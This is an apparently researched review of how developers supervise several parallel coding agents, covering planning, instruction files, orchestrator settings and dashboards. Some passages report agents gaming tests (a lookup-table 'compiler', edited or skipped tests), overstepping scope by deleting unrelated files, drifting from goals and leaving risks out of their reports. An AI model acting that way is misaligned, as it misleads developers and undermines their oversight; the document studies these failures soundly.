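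If the difficulty lies in knowing what to say, people who know the subject should direct agents more successfully. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this with an analysis of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and judged who made the decisions in it. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change and what code to write).

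Claude also rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. Each prompt led to about five agent actions in a typical novice session and about twelve in a typical expert session. The strictest measure of success required a judgement that the person had achieved their aim, plus hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the task's type, subject and estimated value, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

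Working in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations met the strict standard 34% of the time, and everyone else met it 29% of the time. At the shop, a buyer who knows that one supplier enters a price of zero to mean "on request" can state a requirement that the programmer would miss.

The link between expertise and success comes partly from how the study measured them. The expertise rating depends on how precisely people phrase their directions and what they ask Claude to verify, so someone who asks for tests looks more expert and also leaves more evidence of success. Novices also did worse on a looser measure, reaching at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91 to 92% for the others. But that measure also relies on a model's reading of the transcript, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code. The study also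 excluded non-interactive use, where nobody is there to make up for a poor plan.

### Dividing the work

With several agents, the developer also has to decide which agent does what and in which order. ParallelPilot's planner avoids running two tasks at the same time if both change the same file or if one needs the other's result. In the example by Long and colleagues, splitting a list of support tickets into pages and exporting the list both require changes to one file, so the planner puts them in sequence. Tests for the retry feature have to wait until another agent has settled how many retries there are. The planner arranges the five tasks in two rounds across three agents, and a fourth agent would not reduce the number of rounds.

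The second kind of dependency often concerns a decision rather than code. If the plan sets the number of retries beforehand, one agent can write the feature while another writes its tests. A developer can therefore run more work in parallel by making more decisions in advance.

Some decisions have to be the same everywhere, such as whether the database stores prices in euros or cents. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even a single agent would make an important technical choice in one part of a project, forget it, and choose differently hours later, which left "a hodgepodge of a project". Several agents can make incompatible choices from the start. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that such conflicts may lie in plans, tests or remembered assumptions, where comparing changed files doesn't reveal them. One agent may be planning from an old copy of the code while another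 tests a newer one. The paper proposes that each agent declare what it reads, changes and assumes.

Splitting a single task among agents may not be worth the cost. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had an agent build whole programs from specifications, either alone or with the option of delegating parts to other agents. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. The gain from delegation was larger on hard tasks in one of the two benchmarks. Even so, a developer has more reason to run agents in parallel on separate tasks than to split one task among them.

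### When each agent succeeds and the whole fails

Separate tasks can still interfere with each other. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that could come from the shop. One agent speeds up price lookups with a cache, a store of recently used values, and changes the existing update function to delete the stored copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a conflict. But if a customer looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100. The first agent's change created a rule that every price update must clear the cache, but the second agent had no access to that rule.

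Xia and colleagues looked for such failures in pairs of past changes to Django, a web framework. Agents redid both changes separately, and the researchers tested each one alone and then the two together. Only one of 834 runs failed because of the combination. When the researchers instead built tasks in which one change altered a function that the other relied on, 97% of runs failed, and a short message describing the first change prevented 82% of the failures. Neither failure rate applies to everyday work, because the past changes had already been through review, which may have removed any conflicts, and the constructed tasks contained one by design.

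Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested what helps when two requests are bound to interact. They built 155 pairs of requests. In contradictory pairs, both agents must change the same code in ways that clash unless somebody reconciles them. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code must share an interface, such as a function's name or the form of its data. The table shows how often Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests when tested on 85 of the pairs.

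| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent works first, then the other continues from its code | 54% | 77% |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Both work at once and know of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Both work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, but each also sees the other's request and has to solve both | 56% | 83% |

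Even when parallel agents could each check their work against the actual tests for their own request, they succeeded on only 38% of contradictory pairs, compared with 98% for a single agent that had the tests for both requests. Letting agents message each other helped little, because they often read messages too late or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out.

Mediratta and colleagues had separate developers in mind, each with their own agent and no knowledge of the others' plans. A moderator is better placed because all the requests come from one person. If two requests affect the same behaviour, the moderator can give both to one agent or run them one after the other. Running them in sequence cost about the same as running them in parallel with neither agent aware of the other's request. On contradictory pairs, showing both agents both requests cost 2.74 times as much as using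 a single agent. But the moderator first has to notice that the requests interact, which gets harder as the number of requests grows, since ten requests form 45 pairs.

### Instruction files

Decisions that apply to every task belong in an instruction file, so that the developer doesn't have to repeat them in each plan. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files improve results. It used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and 300 tasks from popular projects without them. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with no file and with a file the agent had generated. For the 138 tasks, the agents also worked with the developers' file.

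Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The effect on cost was clearer, with generated files raising it by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks. The developers' files also raised costs, for example from an average of $1.15 to $1.30 per task with Claude Code.

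The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. The files also led agents to run more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews were less useful, since agents took as many steps to find the relevant files with an overview as without one. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend including only what the project's other documentation lacks, such as unusual conventions.

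A second experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no measurable gain in correctness, in three Python projects. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit of up to 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the file reduced how often agents ran the entire test suite unnecessarily.

Both experiments judged success by whether the code worked. A moderator also wants ten agents to name things alike and handle errors the same way, but if an instruction file achieved this, the results would not show the benefit. The experiments are therefore evidence against instruction files as a way to make agents more capable, but they provide little evidence about the files' value for consistency. The models in the first experiment are also about a year old, and its tasks were short, averaging between 12 and 57 steps.

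Agents may follow written instructions less closely in longer sessions. One Reddit poster in the study by Park and colleagues complained that agents quietly gave instructions less weight as the session's record filled up. This developer preferred hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points, such as after every edit. Hooks suit rules that a program can check, such as the list of allowed files, but a rule like "prefer simple solutions" can only go in the instruction file.

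### Passing the test and missing the goal

An agent with a clear acceptance test knows when to stop, but the test may cover too little of the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see the full specification and a set of tests for individual features. A hidden second set tested those features in the combinations the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had built each type of query separately and the types failed when combined.

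The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. In the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that an agent raises its score without achieving the purpose behind it. That label is too broad, since an agent may be unable to make the features work together. Their follow-up suggests both causes. When they made some combined tests visible, the gap for the database task shrank from 35 to 9 points, but for a C compiler it grew by 25 points.

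In a few cases, agents clearly took shortcuts. A C compiler has to translate any program written in C, but one agent assigned to build one ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run chose the table because it compared only visible scores. A moderator who picks the best of several agents' attempts by their test results can make the same mistake.

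An agent can also change the test by editing the expected results, loosening a comparison, or marking the test to be skipped (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026). Some of these edits are legitimate, because a test has to change when the intended behaviour does. Xia and colleagues found that their agents sometimes edited test files, and had to discard those edits to grade the work fairly. A developer can similarly protect the acceptance test by keeping it outside the files the agent may edit. The importer's specification would then let the agent add tests but not alter existing ones.

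If the developer supplies no test, the agent has to decide when it is done. In one task used by Lyu and colleagues, an agent had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original for comparison. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped when its own checks passed, but its version passed 47% of the hidden tests. When the researchers told it to record how the original behaved for every command and option before starting, and to check each recorded behaviour before finishing, it reached 75%, close to the 77% it reached with a team of subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without the instruction, so better models can partly make up for a missing definition of done.

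An automated test can check whether software follows its rules, but somebody still has to try it to judge goals like "fun" or "easy to use". In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), Bai, Jian and colleagues had agents build 3D browser games and then tested each game's rules automatically. Two of the four agents tied on these tests, but people who played the games without knowing which agent had made them preferred one agent's games more than twice as strongly as the other's.

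### Growing scope

An agent may also reach the goal but do more than it requires. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) distinguishes between actions the user requested, side changes the task requires, and expansions of the task's scope. If the shop's agent renames a function, updating the code that calls the function is a required side change, but tidying neighbouring functions expands the scope.

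In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents through 500 harmless tasks, for about 7,500 runs in total. In some runs, agents deleted unrelated files or rewrote settings the user had never mentioned. When the researchers removed the statement of permitted scope from the prompt, the rate of such behaviour in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers this experiment. Qu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents check their actions against the prompt's wording instead of inferring the boundaries from the task. This is a good reason to write down non-goals, but it also suggests that agents may overstep limits the developer didn't think to mention.

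Adding agents can widen the scope further. In a case from *Adversarial Review* (2026), an agent working alone added an option to an astronomy library with a correct 24-line change. In another run, a reviewing agent asked during planning what would happen if a user called a related function separately. The main agent then wrote code for that situation and removed an existing setting, and the resulting 32-line change failed the tests. Even harmless extras add to the moderator's work, because larger changes take longer to review and tend to contain more defects, according to earlier research cited in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026).

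### Drift over long runs

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from its original goal during a run. It is hard to spot because each step looks reasonable by itself, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. One Reddit poster wrote that after several rounds of fixes, an agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions".

Recent evidence conflicts on how often agents drift from their goals. Bai and colleagues found that agents building games rarely lost track of the goal, although the median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours depending on the agent. Still, even the best agent's games met only about 65% of the requirements tested. The agents had a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words and a written plan, and nothing in the task pulled them away from the goal.

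Agents do drift in experiments that add such a pull. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave agents a constraint to follow over several programming steps, then pressured them to break it. The agents were much more likely to abandon a constraint that conflicted with values such as security and privacy than one that supported them. A developer who tells an agent to leave the login check out of a throwaway prototype might therefore find later that the agent has added it anyway. The accumulated record of the session also seemed to contribute to the drift.

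Drift can pass between agents along with that record, so *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) advises developers to watch what each new agent receives when several take turns on a long task. Some Reddit posters keep separate pieces of work in separate sessions, and others use tools that repeat the goal at the end of every prompt. Both habits depend on a written goal that the developer can give to the next agent without the previous agent's history.

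## Adjusting the agents' settings

A setting is a value that the supervisor can change without rewriting the goal, such as how many agents may run at once or how long one may work before software stops it. For example, the supervisor can raise the number of agents in the repository from three to ten without changing the plan for the shop's importer. Settings suit a busy supervisor because one change applies to every agent that starts afterwards. However, most settings act only on things a program can count. A time limit can stop an agent after an hour, but it can't detect that the agent spent that hour on the wrong file.

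### What Symphony lets a team set

OpenAI's engineers built the orchestrator Symphony to avoid steering sessions by hand. It is a good example because its specification is public. Its settings are at the top of WORKFLOW.md, above the prompt that every agent receives, and the team keeps this file with the code. Kotliarskyi and colleagues supply defaults for most settings. In the table, a turn is one stretch of work that ends when the agent returns control to Symphony.

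| What the setting governs | Symphony's default | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents run | 10 at once, with optional lower limits for tasks in a given state | An overloaded computer | More finished work than anyone can review |
| How long they run | 20 turns per session, one hour per turn, five minutes without a sign of activity | A session that hangs for hours | An agent that stays busy with the wrong thing |
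| What they may touch | A separate folder for each task, with further sandbox rules left to the team | Agents overwriting each other's unfinished files | Changes that clash after the merge |
| When they ask for help | Left to the team | A sensitive action that nobody approved | Careless approval |
| Which tasks come first | Highest priority, then oldest, while blocked tasks wait | Work on a task before its prerequisites | A wrong priority or a missing dependency |

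The limit of ten applies only to running agents, not to results waiting for human review. When an agent finishes and moves its task to a state such as "Human Review", Symphony starts the next task in the freed place. If ten agents each finish one task an hour and each result takes 15 minutes to review, they create two and a half hours of reviewing every hour.

Dependabot, a bot that updates dependencies, has a setting that limits how many of its pull requests can be open at once. The default is five, according to *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), so the bot doesn't open a sixth until one has been merged or closed. The number of open pull requests is the better quantity to limit when the moderator's attention is the bottleneck. Symphony has no such setting, but it can run a small program before each attempt and cancel the attempt if the program fails. A team could write a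 program that counts the pull requests awaiting review and fails when there are too many, so that no new agent starts.

### Limits on time, retries and money

Symphony allows 20 turns of up to an hour each, so a session can last 20 hours. These limits don't cap the total time spent on a task, because when a session ends normally, Symphony waits about one second, checks the task and starts another session if the task is still open.

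The five-minute limit catches agents that have stopped reporting activity, but an agent can be active for hours without making progress. In their study of subagents, Lyu and colleagues describe an agent that had worked for hours rebuilding a file-comparison program. When it resumed the same session, it spent the first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. Agents that started from the same code with an empty conversation passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. So a limit that forces a fresh session can be useful even if it doesn't cap the total work.

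If an agent crashes or stalls, Symphony tries again after a delay that depends on the number of the attempt:

delay = min(10 s × 2^(attempt − 1), 300 s)

The first six delays are 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 300 seconds, about ten minutes in total. The sixth would be 320 seconds without the upper limit. The growing delay gives a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, time to clear. If the cause is permanent, such as an expired password, Symphony keeps retrying every five minutes, and its settings include no maximum number of attempts. An agent that fails immediately each time could restart about a hundred times in an eight-hour night.

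Symphony also counts the text that agents process, which is what model providers charge for, but has no setting for a maximum cost. *TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that limits both spending and repeated corrections. The user sets a budget for each 24-hour period. When the budget runs low, the orchestrator pauses between agents, and when the budget runs out, it stops all work until the next period.

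TheBotCompany also gives each piece of work a number of cycles and halves that number whenever a separate checking agent rejects the result. Work that starts with eight cycles can get four, then two, then one more for corrections, for a maximum of 15 in total. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues present halving as a rule of thumb that keeps the total below a known limit, and don't claim it is the best way to divide the cycles.

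### Changing values while agents are running

Symphony watches its settings file and applies new values without restarting, but it need not restart sessions that are already running. If the moderator lowers the limit from ten agents to three while ten are running, all ten continue, and Symphony starts no new agent until eight have finished. A corrected prompt also applies only to later sessions. A new inactivity limit does affect running agents, because Symphony applies it each time it checks them.

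If the edited file contains an error, Symphony keeps the last valid values and shows an error message. A moderator who misses the message may rely on a limit that never took effect. To stop one agent quickly, the moderator has to change the state of its task on the board. Symphony then ends that agent's session at its next check, by default within 30 seconds.

### Thresholds and sentences

In Treude and Poskitt's example, a moderator notices that a bug-finding bot is focusing on cosmetic faults and changes its parameters. Suppose the bot follows fixed rules, rates each fault from 1 to 10 and reports everything above 3. The moderator can raise the threshold to 7, after checking which of last month's reports that would remove. The remaining risk is that the ratings could be wrong. If the bot rates a wrong price 2 because the program didn't crash, the fault goes unreported at either threshold.

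A language-model agent often has no such number, so the moderator instead adds a sentence to its prompt, such as "Concentrate on faults that stop customers from ordering." The agent may then ignore cosmetic faults, but it may also describe them as serious, or stop reporting moderate faults that the moderator wanted to know about. The moderator can find out how the agent will respond only by testing the new prompt.

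One such sentence helped GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild a database tool by telling it to record the original program's behaviour and check its own program against that record. Lyu and colleagues tested this instruction with three models on 16 hard tasks of this kind. The table shows how many times an agent typically ran both programs on the same input, and the average change in the share of hidden tests passed.

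| Model | Comparisons without the sentence | Comparisons with it | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.3 | 23.5 | +6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7 | 8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 10 | −1.5 |

The sentence telling agents to check thoroughly clearly changed the behaviour of the oldest model, but agents using the newest model ran fewer comparisons when given it. Even the gain of 6.7 points came mostly from a few tasks, and the median gain was 1.3. The sentence also did not raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score in a different harness, although that test covered only four tasks. On four other tasks, which had no original program to compare against, the agent did worse every time when told to check every example in the specification.

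Giving an agent more information can also backfire. In experiments with pairs of requests, Mediratta and colleagues let a second agent continue from the first one's code, sometimes with a history of the first agent's edits. The second agent overwrote earlier work in 15% of handovers without the history and 30% with it. It often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at its own request and replaced them.

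A moderator can regain some predictability by having the agent rate each fault and an ordinary program apply the threshold. The threshold is then exact, but someone still has to check the ratings from time to time.

### Bots that work against each other

Two sensible settings can produce a bad result together. One developer told Erlenhov and colleagues about a team with one bot that opened work items for upcoming tasks and another that closed items with too little activity. New items had little activity because nobody had started on them, so the second bot soon closed them, although neither bot was faulty. The team could have exempted items for future work or allowed a longer period of inactivity, but somebody would first have had to look at both bots together.

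Contradictory rules often cause trouble. *The Lion, the Ecologist and the Plankton* (Platis, Erlenhov and Gomes de Oliveira Neto, 2024) reports on a study of 20 bots at a company that develops software for self-driving cars, including interviews with 11 engineers who built or maintained them. A bot that checked coding style could contradict another that formatted the code. Fixes from a general-purpose analysis tool could break the stricter rules of a tool for safety-critical systems. Developers then had to reconcile the bots' suggestions by hand.

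Bots also depended on each other, and four of the 20 mainly produced material for other bots. Delays were most often caused by the absence of something a bot needed to run. The engineers wanted these dependencies documented, but bots rarely got much attention because they were not part of the product, and many had no clear owner. This is one company's experience, and its bots were not coding agents, but the same kind of conflict could easily arise in Symphony. If the shop's full tests take six minutes and the agent reports nothing while they run, the five-minute limit will stop every session that runs them. Symphony will then restart the task, and the limit will stop it again.

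### Noise and how teams reduce it

Bots also compete for attention. *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* (Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues, 2023) draws on surveys of 228 open-source contributors and maintainers and interviews with 21 people experienced with bots. The most frequent complaints were about noise: long comments in the middle of a discussion, repeated messages, and many pull requests in a row. In the interviews by Erlenhov and colleagues, the noise often came from several bots posting at once, each of which might have been tolerable alone.

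*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* studied 1,823 GitHub projects that used Dependabot. Most started with settings that favored frequent updates. About 56% of the configurations had Dependabot check for new versions every day, and 36% raised the limit on open pull requests above five, while only 2% lowered it. But 43% of projects later changed the settings that affect noise, more often to reduce it than to increase it. Of the changes to the limit made more than 90 days after a project adopted Dependabot, 62.5% lowered it.

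Of the 206 projects in the study that removed Dependabot, only 27 gave a reason. Nine blamed too many notifications, and seven said Dependabot opened a separate pull request for every dependency, even when several had to change together. 141 of the 206 switched to another bot or built their own, so most still wanted automation. Of the 131 developers the study also surveyed, about 31% said Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 47% said it did not. One developer thought that people who complained about noise had configured it badly.

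Teams have several remedies, each with a cost:

- **Grouping** puts related updates in one pull request. There is less to open, but when the tests fail, somebody has to find out which update caused it.
- **Scheduling** makes a bot work weekly instead of daily, or keeps it silent during certain hours. Problems then wait longer.
- **Limits** on open pull requests keep the queue short, but a few neglected proposals can block an important one.
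- **Conditions** hold a message back until something has happened. One developer wanted to hear of a pull request only once all tests had passed. With coding agents, this rule would hide every agent that never gets that far.

Wessel and colleagues also designed a mediator bot that collects the other bots' messages and shows a short summary in a separate place. They report that maintainers sometimes could not predict what a bot would do once installed, even after spending time configuring it. They recommend that bot developers document the possible effects of each option with examples. Neither study tested whether quieter settings led to better decisions. The Dependabot figures show what frustrated users changed, which is weaker evidence about what works.

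### When more agents help

The most tempting setting to change is the number of agents. When tasks are separate, the main limit on that number is the moderator's attention. Agents that work on connected tasks or share one large task can also interfere with each other's work.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a feature to add to the same project and let the agents exchange messages. On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this decline may be because a larger team usually has more features to get right. If each added agent brought one more feature, and each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result (about 83%), three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other.

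Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had said it would do. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, but they did not raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. Still, the 2026 models that Mediratta and colleagues tested on contradictory requests had a similar weakness.

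On a single large task, more agents can save time if the parts are separate. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol build Python libraries whose hidden tests checked each module by itself. After five minutes, a team of agents had passed 47% of the tests and a single agent 17%. By the end, the team had passed 71% and the single agent 68%. In their other set of tasks, the tests needed the whole program to run, and the team had no early lead. With cheaper subagents, the team finished below the single agent on both sets and cost more.

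Long runs had more extreme results. On the file-comparison program, a team scored 16 points higher than a single agent but cost $1,201, compared with $260. On a compiler, a team scored 20 points lower. Its main agent had added an error check that rejected a certain piece of text when a line break followed it, a combination that appears in every import line in the language. The agent then ran 27 checks, but all of them used one-line programs and it did not notice the problem. The faulty error check explains only part of the gap, because the team had never passed many of the other tests it failed, even before that change.

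Averages can hide uneven benefits. On five hard programming problems, TheBotCompany averaged 53.2 out of 80, compared with 43.6 for Claude Code with the same model. On one problem, its team scored 48 and the single agent scored zero. Without that problem, the two averages are practically equal. The team did better on two of the other four and worse on two. It lost most clearly on a problem with a short, self-contained solution, where dividing the work only added complexity. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues credit coordination for the higher average, but their workers run one after another, so the result doesn't show whether running agents in parallel helps. The team also had a separate checking phase and repeated planning, and either could explain the gain.

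A scientific coding agent shows the same pattern across models. *DrugCoding* (2026) reports that a multi-agent version did better than a single agent with four of seven models and worse with the other three. The average rose from 96.8% to 97.4%, but only because one model gained 6.2 points. The other six lost about 0.4 points on average. The right number of agents for one model may therefore not suit another.

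### Tuning one setting at a time

The effects of a change are hard to predict, so a moderator needs a routine for testing changes. For example, the shop's moderator might test whether the sentence about faults that stop customers from ordering improves the bug-finding agent.

1. **Choose the measure first.** The moderator could count how many known serious faults the agent finds and how many minutes it takes to read its reports. Counting reports alone would favour an agent that reports nothing.
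2. **Change only the sentence.** If the moderator also switches to a new model or raises the number of agents, nobody can tell which change made the difference.
3. **Compare on similar tasks.** The agent can search old versions of the shop's code, whose faults the team has since found, once with the sentence and once without. Whoever grades the reports should not know which version produced them.
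4. **Keep the old value ready.** If the settings are in a file stored with the code, the moderator can restore the previous version at once. Sessions that were already running during the change should not count for either side.

The third step needs more tasks than people might expect, because an agent's results vary even when nothing changes. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 percentage points on average. On 10 of 30 tasks, repeating the comparison reversed whether subagents appeared to help or hurt.

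If the differences between identical runs follow a bell curve, an average gap of 7 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 8.8. Averaging over n tasks divides that standard deviation by the square root of n. With ten tasks, chance alone typically moves the result by 2.8 points, so a 3-point improvement after a change in settings could easily be due to chance. It takes 40 tasks to halve that uncertainty.

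Few moderators have 40 comparable tasks for every change they consider. They can detect large effects with fewer tasks, and when the effect is small, the cheaper or simpler value is a reasonable choice. A limit on open pull requests or spending needs less testing than a sentence in the agents' instructions, because the moderator already knows what the limit will stop. Those sentences need retesting whenever the model changes, because the one that helped GPT-5.6 Sol had no measurable effect on its successors.

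## What a dashboard shows and what it leaves out

Before a moderator can change a setting or stop an agent, they have to notice that something is wrong, and they can rarely do that by reading the output as it appears. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while the average adult reads about five. A single agent can therefore write six to nine times faster than its moderator reads. Anyone who runs several has to rely on a display that shortens the record.

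### Four things a supervisor may want to know

- **Activity:** Is the agent running, waiting or stopped?
- **Work done:** Which files has it changed, which commands has it run, and what happened?
- **Correctness:** Does the result do what the task specifies?
- **Purpose:** Does the result solve the problem behind the task?

A dashboard can directly show what agents are doing and most of what they have done, because the software records those events itself. It provides much weaker evidence about the work's correctness and purpose.

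| What the supervisor wants to know | What displays report directly | What they only suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The process is alive, or a question is pending | A busy agent is making progress |
| Work done | Changed files, commands and their output | The one-line summary contains what matters |
| Correctness | Results of automated tests | Behaviour outside the tests also works |
| Purpose | Nothing | A task labelled "Completed" has achieved its goal |

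The empty cell matters because agents often misunderstand what developers want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. The search found 16,118 episodes, and in 27% of them the agent had misread the developer's intent. For example, a developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages, but the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. That code may still pass every test. The count includes only misunderstandings that a developer noticed and mentioned in the chat.

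### From event log to one-line status

ParallelPilot, the planning and monitoring tool built by Long and colleagues, keeps a record of each agent in three layers. The raw log contains timestamped prompts, replies and agent activity. A small language model uses new parts of the conversation to write a session memory, which covers decisions, progress and key events in about a page. The same model condenses the full log into one line for the dashboard.

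Each shorter layer can lose different information. The session memory may leave out failed attempts and the exact output of commands. The single line has room for the latest progress but little for caveats, such as "only tested without a network connection".

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of this kind. They had agents work on 37 repair tasks from Python projects in four steps: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risk. After each step, a language model wrote questions about the state of the work, and another run of the model tried to answer them from different records. The table shows its scores, with half credit for partial answers.

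| Record available to the reader | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded, including tool output and reasoning | not given | 92.7% |
| All text visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The user's instructions and all of the agent's reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| A structured summary alone | 3,015 | 45.2% |

The records did not include a one-line status, which would presumably score lower still. Even in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, reports scored 35 percentage points below the full record at the end. One agent working on Django noticed that a password change could cause a server error for some sites when the user returned on another device, but its progress reports never conveyed this.

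Often the report did mention the relevant event, but too vaguely to be useful. One human annotator attributed 55% of the lost information to such cases, and another attributed 59%. For instance, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program without explaining that the agent had written two test scripts with different jobs.

These scores depend on the questions, which a model wrote from the full record. Some cover details, such as script names, that few supervisors need. However, the gap was still 36 points on the questions that two models independently rated as relevant to supervision, though nobody asked actual supervisors which questions were relevant.

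Agents answered 93.6% of the questions when asked directly, so the missing information was usually available, but a supervisor has to know what to ask. Specifying in advance what a report must cover can help. In a separate test by Xu and colleagues, adding a general summary raised the score only from 51% to 52%, while a summary with set headings raised it to 60%. Summaries aimed at the categories that agents most often neglected in their reports reached 69%, but they were typically 5,700 characters long. Ten of those would take about 40 minutes to read at an average pace.

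### Completion, questions, errors and delays

In the interviews that preceded ParallelPilot, Long and colleagues found that four signals most often made developers step in:

- **Completion:** the session is ready for its next task.
- **Question:** the agent needs clarification.
- **Error:** a command or the agent itself has failed.
- **Unexpected delay:** a step takes much longer than usual, such as a deployment that normally takes three minutes and is still running after ten.

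Questions and errors called for an immediate response, yet developers missed them more than the other signals, partly because of how they monitored their agents. Ten of the 14 kept every session visible at once, but the windows had to be so small that details were easy to miss. Some watched for a spinner to stop, but they still had to open the window to find out whether the agent had finished, failed or asked a question. The other four gave each agent a full screen and couldn't see the other agents while they watched it.

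Developers also missed signals because they were absorbed in another session. When this happens, a blocked agent sits idle until someone looks. The drone operators in the earlier experiment had the same difficulty.

All four signals mainly concern activity. An agent that works steadily on the wrong problem asks no questions, reports no errors and finishes on time, so the dashboard shows only a completion signal.

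### How ParallelPilot works

ParallelPilot runs next to the developer's usual terminals and editor. In its planning view, the developer can drag tasks to other agents or rounds, or ask an assistant to compare plans. The assistant also marks tasks that hold up later work, so the developer knows which to check first. ParallelPilot then prepares a separate copy of the code and a starting prompt for each agent.

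During the run, the logger checks for new conversation every two seconds. It writes the three layers itself, so developers don't have to interrupt an agent for a progress report.

The dashboard sorts tasks into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". A running task has a blue card showing the one-line summary and the files its agent has touched. A second, larger model searches the raw logs for the four signals. If it finds a question, an error or a long silence, the card turns yellow and blinks, with a line explaining why. The developer can open the agent's terminal from the card and answer there.

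When an agent reports that it has finished a task, the card turns green, but the task moves to "Done" only after the developer confirms the result. The display therefore separates the agent's report from the developer's acceptance, but it doesn't show whether the developer looked at the code before confirming.

### More tickets, but no clear gain in control

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers at their company, most of whom had little experience with parallel agents. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on six tickets for a dating app and up to 20 minutes on six for a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one app and GitHub Copilot alone for the other. The researchers varied the order and which tool was used for which app. Without ParallelPilot, participants could still plan with the agent, open several sessions and keep notes.

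| Measure (averages unless noted) | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
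| Felt in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

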